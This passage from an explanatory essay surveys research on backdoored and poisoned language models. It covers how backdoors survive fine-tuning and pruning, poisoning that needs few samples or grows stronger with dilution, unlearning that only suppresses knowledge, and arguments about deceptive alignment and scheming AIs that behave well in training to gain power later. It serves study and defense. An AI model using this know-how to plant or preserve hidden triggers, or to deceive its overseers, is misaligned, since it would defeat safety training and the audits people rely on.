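| Face | Idle neurons | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face | Busy neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Idle neurons | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Busy neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Idle neurons | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Busy neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

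Only the traffic-sign network clearly fits the prediction. In the face network, fine-tuning completely removed a backdoor that it should hardly have affected. In the speech network, fine-tuning worked slightly worse against the backdoor in busy neurons. Pruning first then cut that backdoor's success rate from 52 percent to 0, although pruning was supposed to remove only decoys.

The zero-gradient argument holds for a neuron that is inactive on every training input, but the experiment may not have met that condition. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by average activity, so some "idle" neurons may have fired occasionally and received some gradient. Changes in earlier layers may also have reactivated others.

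The traffic-sign figures count any wrong classification of a triggered sign, compared with accuracy on clean signs. Part of the remaining 29 or 37 percent may therefore be ordinary mistakes on harder images rather than a working backdoor.

Combining the two steps was still the best defense overall, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points compared with the undefended network. Liu and colleagues did not claim it would stop every attacker. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise must eventually erase any backdoor, though at the extreme this amounts to retraining the network from scratch. They tested only convolutional networks with ReLU neurons, not language models with SwiGLU neurons.

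### How a busy neuron can keep a backdoor

A neuron can be active on every training input and still have a weight that training never changes. This happens when the input multiplied by that weight is zero throughout the training data, which makes the weight's gradient zero.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs. One is present in ordinary text, and the other appears only with the trigger. Their weights are 1 and 4, the bias stays at 0, and the outgoing weight stays at 1. On a clean input (1, 0), the neuron outputs 1. On a triggered input (1, 1), it outputs 5.

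Now suppose the target output in safety training is 0.8 on the clean input. Gradient descent lowers the first weight to 0.8 and leaves the second at 4, because the second input was always 0. The triggered output is now 4.8, so the neuron has kept 96 percent of its response to the trigger. Pruning by activity would not remove this neuron, because it fires on every input.

In a language model, a trigger is usually a direction in the residual stream rather than a separate input line, and it may overlap with ordinary text. The effect of clean training then depends on the overlap. Consider the case where a clean input and the trigger are both vectors of length 1 and both activate the same neuron. A training step on the clean input that changes the neuron's weighted sum for that input by 1 also changes its sum for the trigger, by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a cosine of 0.1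 means the trigger's sum changes by a tenth as much.

Further training should therefore fail to remove a planted behavior when the training data contain neither the trigger nor anything much like it, whether the behavior sits in idle units or busy ones. It should succeed when the data activate the weights behind the behavior and the behavior causes errors on those data. So a backdoor's survival is not evidence that it sits in idle units.

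Weight decay is unlikely to help much during brief safety training, because fine-tuning typically uses a much lower learning rate than pretraining. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by only about 0.1 percent in 1,000 steps and takes about 693,000 steps to halve.

### Backdoors that survive in language models

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors planted in language models by fine-tuning can persist through later safety training, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues note in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026).

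An attacker can also plant a backdoor much earlier, in the pretraining data. Developers pretrain language models on huge amounts of public text that nobody has fully checked, but they usually select the data for post-training (the stage that turns the model into an assistant or agent) more carefully. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether clean post-training removes such a backdoor from agents, which can run commands as well as write text.

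The backdoor survived, but how often it worked depended greatly on the trigger. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the planted action appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of tests with one kind of trigger and 10.5 percent of tests with another.

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes a backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single attempt. If attempts are independent and every test is equally hard, a best-of-32 rate of 92.7 percent corresponds to a success rate of about 8 percent per attempt, and 10.5 percent to about 0.3 percent. Those rates may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. A low final rate could mean that post-training weakened the backdoor or that the backdoor was weak from the start.

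On clean prompts, the measured rate of the planted action was 0.0 percent for every model size and training stage, so ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor and clean post-training had no misbehavior to correct. These results fit the gradient argument well, but they don't show which units carried the backdoor.

If further training doesn't affect a backdoor, changing the model's activations directly might. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs.

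They wanted a method for people who download modified models from strangers. Over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has altered them to rarely refuse requests. The weights of all these models differ from the originals, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a backdoor.

Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models. It worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoors across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but building it requires knowing the trigger, and a user who knew that would already know about the backdoor.

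The failure is modest evidence that these backdoors have no common switch, although the researchers could have missed a better direction. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a defense, like a backdoor, can look harmless because the tests don't detect the harm.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, rather than rising in proportion to it.

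"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, using more data for larger models. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant, even though the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest. Poisoning during fine-tuning followed the same pattern.

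The theory of gradient starvation may explain Souly and colleagues' result. If the trigger is the only clue to the next words in a poisoned document, common features can't starve it of gradient, so each such document pushes the model to link the trigger to those words. Adding clean text spaces these pushes further apart but doesn't weaken them. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation by tracking individual features, so it remains plausible but unconfirmed.

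Given this finding, a developer can't assume that a few harmful documents will have no effect just because the rest of the dataset is enormous. However, the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the largest current models are probably much bigger.

Mixing clean data into poisoned data can even strengthen the poison's effect. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Each example began with a prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such "inoculation" prompts to keep bad behavior in the training data from spreading to other situations.

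Models trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers about 7 percent of the time, a rate similar to that of untrained models. The researchers then mixed in clean examples that had a normal assistant prompt, so that only 20 percent of the training examples were poisoned. Under the inoculation prompt, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 16 percent, and the misaligned answers themselves were worse. Under the assistant prompt, the rate didn't change.

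Clarke and colleagues explain this as a competition between two features, the task and the trigger. The two always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model can learn to link the bad behavior to either. Regularization (pressure toward small weights) favors the link to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger are inconsistent with that link, so the model learns to link the behavior to the trigger instead.

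A small regression with made-up numbers shows the effect. Let the strength of the behavior be

w₁ × task + w₂ × trigger.

When present, the task feature has a value of 3 and the trigger feature a value of 1. The poisoned examples call for a strength of 1:

3w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. If the trigger appears with an unrelated task, the behavior's strength is only 0.1, and a tester might conclude that the poison had failed.

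Clean examples of the original task add a second condition:

3w₁ = 0.

The only solution is now w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The trigger alone now produces the behavior at full strength, up from a tenth, even though every added example was harmless.

This closely resembles gradient starvation, because the task feature deprives the trigger feature of gradient until the clean data remove its advantage. The effect occurs only if the trigger appears in the poisoned data but not in the clean data.

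Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in other settings, including a digit classifier with mislabeled images. They used small models and datasets built for the purpose, and a rise from 7 to 16 percent is far from a reliable backdoor. They also mixed the clean and poisoned data, so the result doesn't show that later training on clean data would strengthen a backdoor. It does mean that checking each dataset separately can miss a danger that appears only when a developer combines them.

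Reading the data may not be enough either. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text has no obvious connection to the trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that this can transfer a backdoor, as well as a tendency to hack in an agentic task. The effect depended strongly on the setup, so the result shows that such transfer is possible but isn't evidence that it is common.

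### Where fine-tuning puts a new behavior

Researchers can look for where a planted behavior sits by comparing a model before and after they plant it. An early attempt, described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, compared latents from sparse dictionaries in "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears.

The more sensitive of the two methods tracked how latents changed between two stages of the same model's training, but it required both versions of the model and the data used to train them. The other method trained a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both versions at once. The crosscoder found latents for the planted behavior but could not separate them from many others that had changed for unrelated reasons.

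Shone and Dunlap compared neurons instead. Fine-tuning doesn't move or rename neurons, so each neuron in a fine-tuned model has an exact counterpart in the base model, and matching them doesn't require a dictionary.

Shone and Dunlap applied their comparison method to three kinds of model organism: models with backdoors, models that had learned a trait through subliminal learning, and models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad advice about one narrow topic makes a model malicious on unrelated topics. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They could use the method to find neurons behind the trained behavior and to build auditing methods that detect the behavior from the weights.

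Fine-tuning can produce a new behavior by making an existing neuron fire in a new situation, while the vector that neuron adds to the residual stream stays much the same. For example, a model that can already write insecure code needs only a new link between a trigger and that ability.

The theory of early advantage may explain why training would favor this. The gradient on a neuron's incoming weights depends on how closely the neuron's output vector aligns with the direction that would reduce the error. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with that direction. A neuron whose output is already relevant might have a cosine of 0.5 and so, other things being equal, get a gradient about 32 times as large.

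Adam makes the step sizes more equal, but a step of the same size still reduces the error more when taken in the neuron with the relevant output. A nearly closed gate puts an idle neuron at a further disadvantage by shrinking its gradient again. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why an idle neuron would usually lose to one with a useful function.

Other studies of emergent misalignment support the same conclusion. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their importance to the behavior in three separately fine-tuned models. Three of the top five heads were in the same positions in all three models, which would be unlikely if each run had built its own circuit in whatever capacity was free.

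The researchers then replaced the selected heads' contributions with those from the base model. The models gave far fewer misaligned answers than they did after the same replacement in random heads from the same layers, and their answers remained coherent. In a harmless medical fine-tune, replacing the heads' contributions barely changed the model's preferences between answers.

The number of correct answers on a 30-question mathematics test changed by at most one, but a test this short could easily have missed a small loss of ability. The intervention also doesn't show that the selected heads are the whole circuit, or that all of them are necessary.

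OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a similar search, which used sparse autoencoders to find the latents whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several of these latents represented misaligned personas, and intervening on them showed that they helped cause the misaligned behavior. A persona that the model can adopt on any topic would explain how training on bad advice about one subject affects its answers on others.

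Ordinary fine-tuning can work in the same way. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compared a cybersecurity model, Foundation-Sec, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with the same architecture. Both used the same basic circuit to classify code in PowerShell, a scripting language. Fine-tuning for cybersecurity had apparently changed how much certain heads contributed rather than building a new detector.

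A neuron that learned an obscure function in pretraining may rarely fire on ordinary text, yet fine-tuning could still reuse that function. Shone and Dunlap's result is therefore evidence against the idea that planted behaviors fill blank neurons, but weaker evidence about whether they use rarely active neurons that already have a function.

Their comparison also requires the base model, because you can't tell which neurons changed from the fine-tuned model alone. If a behavior entered during pretraining, there may be no clean earlier version of the model to compare with.

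Blank capacity could still hide a behavior, because Zeng and colleagues showed that someone can make dormant neurons carry a triggered behavior that benchmarks miss. This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's finding, which is about where fine-tuning puts a behavior, not where a person could deliberately put one.

Where a planted behavior is likely to be therefore depends on how the model was made. If only training has changed the weights, an auditor has more reason to look for familiar neurons that fire in unfamiliar situations. If unknown people have had access to the model, the auditor should also check its dormant neurons.

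## Behaviors nobody planted: rare tokens, fine-tuning and unlearning

Ordinary training has also left models with behavior that developers didn't intend and didn't find in testing. One well-documented example involves words that a model almost never saw in training, and others involve abilities that developers tried to suppress or delete.

### Tokens that training almost never used

Developers usually fix a language model's vocabulary before they train the model. They run a program over a collection of text to find frequent strings and give them their own tokens. They often train the model on different text, so a string with its own token can be nearly absent from the training text.

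The string " davidjl" seems to be one of these. In 2023 Simon Willison, a software developer, reported on his blog that GPT-4 returned "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when asked to repeat it. The name may come from a Reddit user who posted 163,477 times in a forum for counting.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) first drew wide attention to such tokens in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They had been sorting the tokens of GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-J, into clusters of related meaning. They explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) that the same odd strings kept appearing near the centers of unrelated clusters, and that these strings were also closest to the center of the whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

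GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced strange output when prompts contained these tokens. Many of the tokens made the output vary between runs at settings that should have made it repeatable. One model reliably insulted Watkins. Within days of the first post, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but an older model still behaved strangely.

### What training does to an absent token

Each token has an embedding, a row of numbers that enters the residual stream when the token appears in a prompt. If the token never appears in training, its row gets no gradient from use as an input. The row keeps its random starting values, except for any shrinkage from weight decay.

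The model also has a row of output weights for each token, which it uses to score that token as the next one. These weights do change, even for an absent token. Let h be the model's final list of numbers at some position and p the probability it gives to the token. Whenever the token is not the correct next one, gradient descent changes its output row by

−η × p × h,

where η is the learning rate. For a token that never occurs, every step has this form. All absent tokens therefore move in roughly the same direction, away from the average h, until their probabilities are close to zero.

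GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output. If a token never appears in the training data, training adjusts its row only to keep the model from producing it. The model then uses that row when the token appears in a prompt, which may be why models have trouble repeating these tokens.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this into a method for finding under-trained tokens automatically. They first examine the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for entries that ordinary text can't produce. They then look for weights that suggest a token is under-trained, such as output rows that resemble those of tokens known to be unused, or unusually small input rows. Finally, they ask the model to repeat the candidates. They typically found that 0.1 to 1 percent of a model's vocabulary was under-trained.

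In a vocabulary the size of GPT-J's, that would be about 50 to 500 tokens. Each has an input row of 4,096 numbers, so even 500 of them account for only about 2 million of the model's 6 billion weights.

These rows are the clearest natural example of rarely trained weights affecting behavior in ways that ordinary tests miss. They are unused on nearly all text, and a benchmark is unlikely to contain their tokens, but the model's output changes sharply when one of those tokens appears.

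But the row only supplies an arbitrary input. The behavior comes from the rest of the network, which is well trained but never learned to handle that input. Nothing in training rewarded this response, so training could not have shaped it toward a goal. The insults are reliable because the same row enters the network every time, so their reliability isn't evidence of a goal. They do show that a meaningless input can trigger something the model learned elsewhere.

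Under-trained tokens are also much easier to find than most hidden behaviors. A developer can test all 50,257 tokens one at a time, but there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs. An exhaustive search for a trigger made of several common tokens would be impractical, and the tokens' embeddings would look normal.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

An under-trained token exposes weights that received little training. Fine-tuning can leave something more capable in the model, an ability it learned thoroughly in pretraining but no longer displays.

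Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning creates and removes abilities or mostly adjusts how a model uses them. They studied tasks defined by explicit procedures, where an ability is easier to track than in natural language. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying abilities. It usually added a small transformation on top, which they call a "wrapper", that made the abilities look changed. When they trained the model further on a task where a wrapped ability was useful, the model began using that ability again within a few gradient steps.

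A small calculation shows why recovery can be so fast. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and a circuit from pretraining scores the right one 5 points above the wrong one, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.993. Fine-tuning then subtracts 6 from the right answer's score. This lowers its probability to 0.27 but leaves the circuit untouched.

Suppose new training rewards the right answer and changes only that offset. With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises the offset by 0.73 and the second by 0.57. After these two steps, the right answer is again the more likely one, with a probability of 0.57. A network that had lost the circuit would have to rebuild it from small weights, where learning is slow.

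The theory of competition also suggests why training would add a wrapper instead of dismantling the circuit. Dismantling the circuit requires changing many more weights than adding an offset does. Once the offset has removed most of the error, little gradient remains to change anything else, and weight decay acts too slowly during fine-tuning to remove the circuit.

Jain and colleagues point out that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on a seemingly unrelated task. The tasks they studied are much simpler than the behavior of a commercial model, so "rarely" in their finding should not be read as a rate for large systems.

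Suppression can also affect answers without producing a refusal. In a preliminary study from November 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team gave multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 48.1 percent when the question implied harm. The team traced the effect to attention circuits that were active while the model answered. The model could still produce the correct answers, and no idle unit had to become active for it to do so.

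### How quickly suppressed abilities return

Some developers go further and try to delete dangerous knowledge through unlearning, additional training meant to remove one kind of knowledge while leaving the rest of the model intact.

Unlearning often doesn't last. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes, citing seven studies, that a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning (fine-tuning meant to restore the removed ability) can defeat current unlearning methods.

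An unlearned model that quickly recovers knowledge may have kept it all along, or may have learned it again from the new training data. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test that separates these explanations. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan). The training data could not have supplied those answers, so most of them must have come from what remained in the weights.

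Changing the prompt is sometimes enough to recover information a model was meant to forget. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which passed standard tests of forgetting could still reveal the information when researchers changed the questions and prompted strategically. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, recovered facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

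Developers of unlearning methods have begun to plan for this. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), which introduces a method called K-FADE, found that reapplying the same weight changes after fine-tuning maintains the effect and takes little compute. The paper describes the effect on dangerous questions as "output suppression", a more modest claim than removal.

### What multiple-choice scores missed

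Shone and Dunlap's study is the most detailed look inside unlearned models so far. They examined public models that other groups had trained to lose knowledge of cyberattacks, and asked whether the facts were gone and how each method had lowered the models' scores.

The score comes from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it with an unlearning method called CUT. CUT looked very successful on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. It targeted biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry.

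| Questions | Correct before CUT | Correct after CUT |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| WMDP chemistry | 44.2% | 40.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a broad test) | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Computer security questions in MMLU | 63.0% | 50.0% |

Guessing among four options scores 25 percent on average. The cybersecurity set has 1,987 questions, so a guesser's score would typically vary by about one point. A score of 24.9 percent is therefore no better than guessing.

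But to choose a letter, the model must favor the right answer and then connect it to A, B, C or D. Damage to either step can reduce the score to chance. Shone and Dunlap therefore removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers.

Xinzhiyuan reports that 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the models had scored close to 25 percent on the ordinary test.

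The new measure could overstate how much knowledge remained, because a model may prefer an answer for its natural wording without knowing the fact. It could also understate what remained, because some of the original correct answers may have been lucky guesses. If Zephyr either knew a fact or guessed, a score of 42.9 percent would mean that it knew the facts for about 24 percent of the questions and guessed another 19 percent correctly. Even if it kept all of that knowledge, it would then rank the right answer first on only about two-thirds of the questions it originally got right, assuming it ranked the answers to the rest at random. So a model that still ranks the right answer first on most of those questions may have lost almost no knowledge.

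The results for the other nine models are harder to interpret. These models may have lost the facts, or their unlearning may have disrupted both the ranking of full answers and the choice of letters.

### Two ways to hide an answer

Shone and Dunlap found that the methods lowered scores in two main ways.

One group of methods works much like a backdoor. Text about cybersecurity acts as the trigger and disrupts the computation that would normally lead to the answer. On other topics the model works as usual. According to Xinzhiyuan, the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test belong to this group. The developers trained the models to perform poorly on one topic, and this produced a backdoor-like trigger that nobody had set out to plant.

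The theory of shared pathways may explain this. Unlearning methods train on text about the subject and are tested on separate questions. A change that erases one fact lowers the training loss only on text about that fact. A change that detects the subject and disrupts what follows lowers the loss on every example, so it gets a consistent gradient and grows faster. It also carries over to new questions, which makes the unlearning look general.

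The other mechanism blocks the answer near the output. Four methods work this way: gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly; the related methods NPO and SimNPO; and TAR, which was meant to withstand later fine-tuning. The right answer seems to emerge partway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. The unlearned models use neurons that were already active on all kinds of text to do this. Most of the methods made those neurons 3 to 50 times as active as before, and TAR made them hundreds of times as active.

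Counting idle units would miss the suppressing neurons here, because they are among the most active in the model. The count could also include neurons whose activity hasn't changed, because a few hugely amplified neurons can push the others' dormancy scores below the threshold.

Unlearning with K-FADE or CUT shifts the model's internal activity on cybersecurity questions in one consistent direction. To test their explanation, the researchers canceled this shift. The correct answer then ranked first on 72–84 percent of questions, up from 32–47 percent. Canceling one shift can't teach a model thousands of facts, so those answers must already have been available in the weights.

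In some of the models, they also returned a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons, or roughly one in 10,000, to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers then ranked first again. The experiment requires the original model for comparison. It brought back only some answers, so it doesn't show that every fact had survived.

### Hiding a topic and removing a fact

Removing a fact seems to take far more neurons than hiding it. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap tried to make a model get 18 facts wrong by switching off the neurons involved in recalling them. Xinzhiyuan reports that 15 of these facts each required switching off between 44 and 273 neurons. A few dozen neurons could therefore partly explain how a whole subject is suppressed, while removing a single fact could take several times as many.

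The model also behaved differently when researchers disrupted recall itself by intervening on the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. Instead of Gabriel García Márquez, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer who fit the remaining clues. In most of the unlearned models, by contrast, the right answer usually still ranked first once the letters were removed.

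Even this test can't fully distinguish deletion from disruption, because switching off a neuron also blocks any contribution from the intact weights behind it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies unlearning in a network simple enough to understand by reading its weights. "Positive" neurons detect combinations of inputs that represent concepts, and "negative" neurons cancel false detections. Suppose a positive neuron adds 1 to the output when its concept is present. Unlearning could bring the output to 0 by reducing that contribution to 0, which removes the concept, or by making a negative neuron subtract 1, which leaves it in the network.

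The comparison with rare tokens matters most for the question of unused capacity. The under-trained rows go unused and hold no organized ability. The unlearned models hold an organized ability that the usual test misses, but they regularly use its parts. Training on ordinary text would help preserve any parts that also serve harmless topics, as the "John" neuron does.

This sharing also makes it difficult to remove one capability without damaging others. On Zephyr, CUT lowered accuracy on ordinary computer security questions by 13 points while barely affecting general knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that models aren't organized in a way that lets developers remove a single capability after the model has learned it, and instead filters the pretraining data to keep the model from learning it.

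## The argument that training could preserve a hidden aim

Unlearned models hold knowledge that ordinary tests miss, but nothing suggests that they hold a hidden aim. Some alignment researchers worry that a future model could have one, and would behave well during training to get the chance to act differently later. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from ARC, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, calls this possibility deceptive alignment.

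In 2021, several posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, connected this worry to lottery tickets. If training mostly selects from subnetworks that already exist when it starts, it might select a deceptive one.

### Demski's argument

Abram Demski, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), listed the argument among several claims he called contentious. Its premises are roughly these:

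1. A large network with random weights contains an enormous number of subnetworks, or tickets.
2. Training mainly selects among these tickets. It strengthens those that fit the training data and weakens the rest.
3. Some tickets behave well on the training data and badly in other situations.
4. Such a ticket has the same training loss as a harmless one, so selection by loss can't separate them.

If all four hold, a deceptive ticket has some chance of winning. This would undermine safety methods designed only to keep a network harmless, on the assumption that it starts out that way.

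Demski supports the third premise with an argument about backdoors. If a developer trains a network on some data, an attacker could add examples that teach the same network to misbehave on a trigger while still doing everything the developer wanted. If networks learn by finding tickets, the randomly initialized network must already have contained a ticket for the backdoored behavior, and that ticket also fits the developer's original data. Demski first devised this as an argument against a strong form of the lottery ticket hypothesis because he thought the conclusion was silly, but he later became less sure that it was.

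Much of the argument depends on which form of the hypothesis is true. LessWrong's topic page *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes winning tickets as subnetworks that approximate the final behavior before training. That is a stronger claim than Frankle and Carbin's.

### Does a random network contain a planner?

If a network can implement a deceptive planner at all, a moderately larger random network almost certainly contains one, in the sense that removing exactly the right weights would leave it. The original proof by Malach and colleagues needed a random network wider than the target network it had to contain by a factor of about d⁴l², where d is the target's width and l its depth. A later proof, listed in a comment on *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review of the debate, reduced this factor to about log(dl). For a target with a width of 1,000 and a depth of 50, the factor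 falls from about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to about 11, ignoring constants.

But the subnetwork's behavior comes almost entirely from the choice of those weights, since a network with a billion weights has 2 to the power of a billion possible subnetworks. A commenter on *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* objected that a rock "contains" deceptive agents in the same sense, since some way of reading its physical states as computations would yield a deceptive agent.

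Gradient descent can strengthen a subnetwork only if its output already affects the loss while the rest of the network is still attached. This requirement rules out complex circuits, because random weights are very unlikely to form one. An edge detector might need the right sign on each of nine weights. A random set of nine has a 1 in 512 chance of being right, so a layer with a few thousand filters will contain several. A circuit that needs the right sign on 1,000 weights has a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰¹ at any one location. A trillion locations and a trillion workable versions of the circuit would improve those odds by a factor of only 10²⁴.

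A deceptive planner would probably need far more than 1,000 suitable weights. It would also have to represent that training exists and how to recognize it, which the network can learn only from data. A complete, working deceptive planner is therefore very unlikely to exist before training starts, although the random weights may contain simple pieces that training could later build into one.

Backdoors don't change this. *Quarantine: Sparsity Can Uncover the Trojan Attack Trigger for Free*, a 2022 paper on backdoored image networks, used pruning to isolate a subnetwork that kept nearly all of the planted behavior but could no longer do the ordinary task. This shows that a planted behavior can occupy a separable part of a trained network. It doesn't show that this part produced the behavior before the networks trained on examples containing the trigger, because they had already done so when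 the subnetwork was isolated.

### Wentworth's restatement

johnswentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, also doubted that random networks contain complex circuits such as dog detectors. John Wentworth, who posts under that name, proposed a different kind of ticket. In very large networks, each weight often changes very little during training. A linear approximation then describes everything that training can reach:

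F(x) = f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · df/dθ(x, θ₀).

Here f(x, θ₀) is the random network's output on input x, Δθ is the list of changes to its weights, and df/dθ is how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. Every choice of Δθ gives a different function F, and each function is a ticket. Wentworth calls the set of all these tickets the parameter tangent space. He suggests that training discards the tickets that don't fit the data and in effect picks one of the others at random.

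A toy example shows what is right and what is misleading about this picture. Suppose a network outputs 0 on its only training input, where the target is 1. Two weight changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, raise that output equally, so any pair with Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 1 fits perfectly. On an unseen input, the output is Δ₁ − Δ₂, because the first change raises it and the second lowers it. The tickets (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have zero training loss, but on the unseen input the first gives 1 and the second gives −1.

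However, gradient descent doesn't draw from these tickets at random. Both changes have the same gradient, so they grow together and always end at (0.5, 0.5), which gives 0 on the unseen input. Other starting weights would lead to another ticket, so results can vary between runs. But equal loss doesn't mean an equal chance of winning, although Demski's fourth premise seems to require that it does.

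Commenters on Wentworth's post raised other problems. Some cited random networks that perform fairly well after pruning. Wentworth replied that removing weights changes what the remaining neurons compute, so pruning is itself a kind of training. Demski thought that requiring a single neuron to do the whole job before training was too strict, since gradient descent could easily combine several neurons that each do part of it. He also acknowledged that being present at the start may not be the same as being easy for gradient descent to find.

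Vanessa Kosoy suggested testing the restatement by solving for the best function in the tangent space and comparing it with a normally trained network. Another commenter, interstice, replied that researchers had done this on problems that weren't very hard, and that the linear versions usually performed somewhat worse. The linear versions also can't explain how networks learn new features, because what each neuron computes stays fixed.

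That last objection is serious. Neurons in Pinson's networks turned toward useful directions before they grew, and the circuits that Singh and colleagues traced took over parts from one another. In these cases, training selected starting points but also built something new from them. A deceptive circuit could still arise this way, but only if it improved the model's performance, or barely reduced it, at each stage as it formed.

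### An idle planner would fade, and a working one would not be idle

Suppose a deceptive circuit did form. Whether training preserves it depends on whether the model uses it.

Weight decay would slowly erase a circuit that does nothing during pretraining. A planner is likely to fade faster than a single neuron because its signal has to pass through many weights in a row. If it passes through ten, halving each weight reduces the signal to about a thousandth (1/2¹⁰) of its original strength, ignoring biases and normalization. Noise from ordinary training could also disrupt the circuit, and nothing would repair it.

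A circuit is less likely to be removed if it stops being useful only after pretraining, because it could then survive fine-tuning for the same reasons a planted backdoor can. But it would first have had to be useful for something during pretraining.

Deceptive alignment, as its proponents usually describe it, differs from both cases. The model's planning circuit selects good behavior as a means to the model's aim. The circuit therefore repeatedly helps produce the right answer, gets gradient whenever it makes a mistake, and keeps its weights because they reduce the loss. It would be one of the more active parts of the network by any measure.

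Only the decision to misbehave would be rare, and that decision might not need separate weights. A general planner that usually chooses to cooperate could choose differently when its circumstances change, just as a chess program doesn't need a separate circuit for each position. Removing dormant units would leave such a planner intact. So the lottery-ticket argument gives little reason to look for a hidden aim in unused capacity, even if the worry about deceptive alignment is correct.

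Weight decay puts some pressure on a working planner. If recognizing training and keeping a separate aim required extra weights, an honest circuit with the same outputs would have a smaller penalty. But a capable model may already need planning and knowledge about AI training for ordinary tasks. The extra penalty could then be very small, though nobody knows its size.

### Counting possible aims

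The counting argument for deceptive alignment doesn't depend on tickets. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argues that deception is the default outcome. If the outcome depends heavily on what a model learns first, he expects gradient descent to extend the time horizon of an existing goal more easily than it builds an accurate representation of the intended one. If the order of learning matters little, he expects a preference for simple models to favor deceptive ones, although a preference for fast computation would favor honest ones.

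Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the argument in detail. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A very wide range of long-term goals could motivate scheming, since more power would help achieve almost any of them. A model that performs well without scheming needs a more specific goal. If most of the possible models that score well are therefore schemers, training seems likely to produce one.

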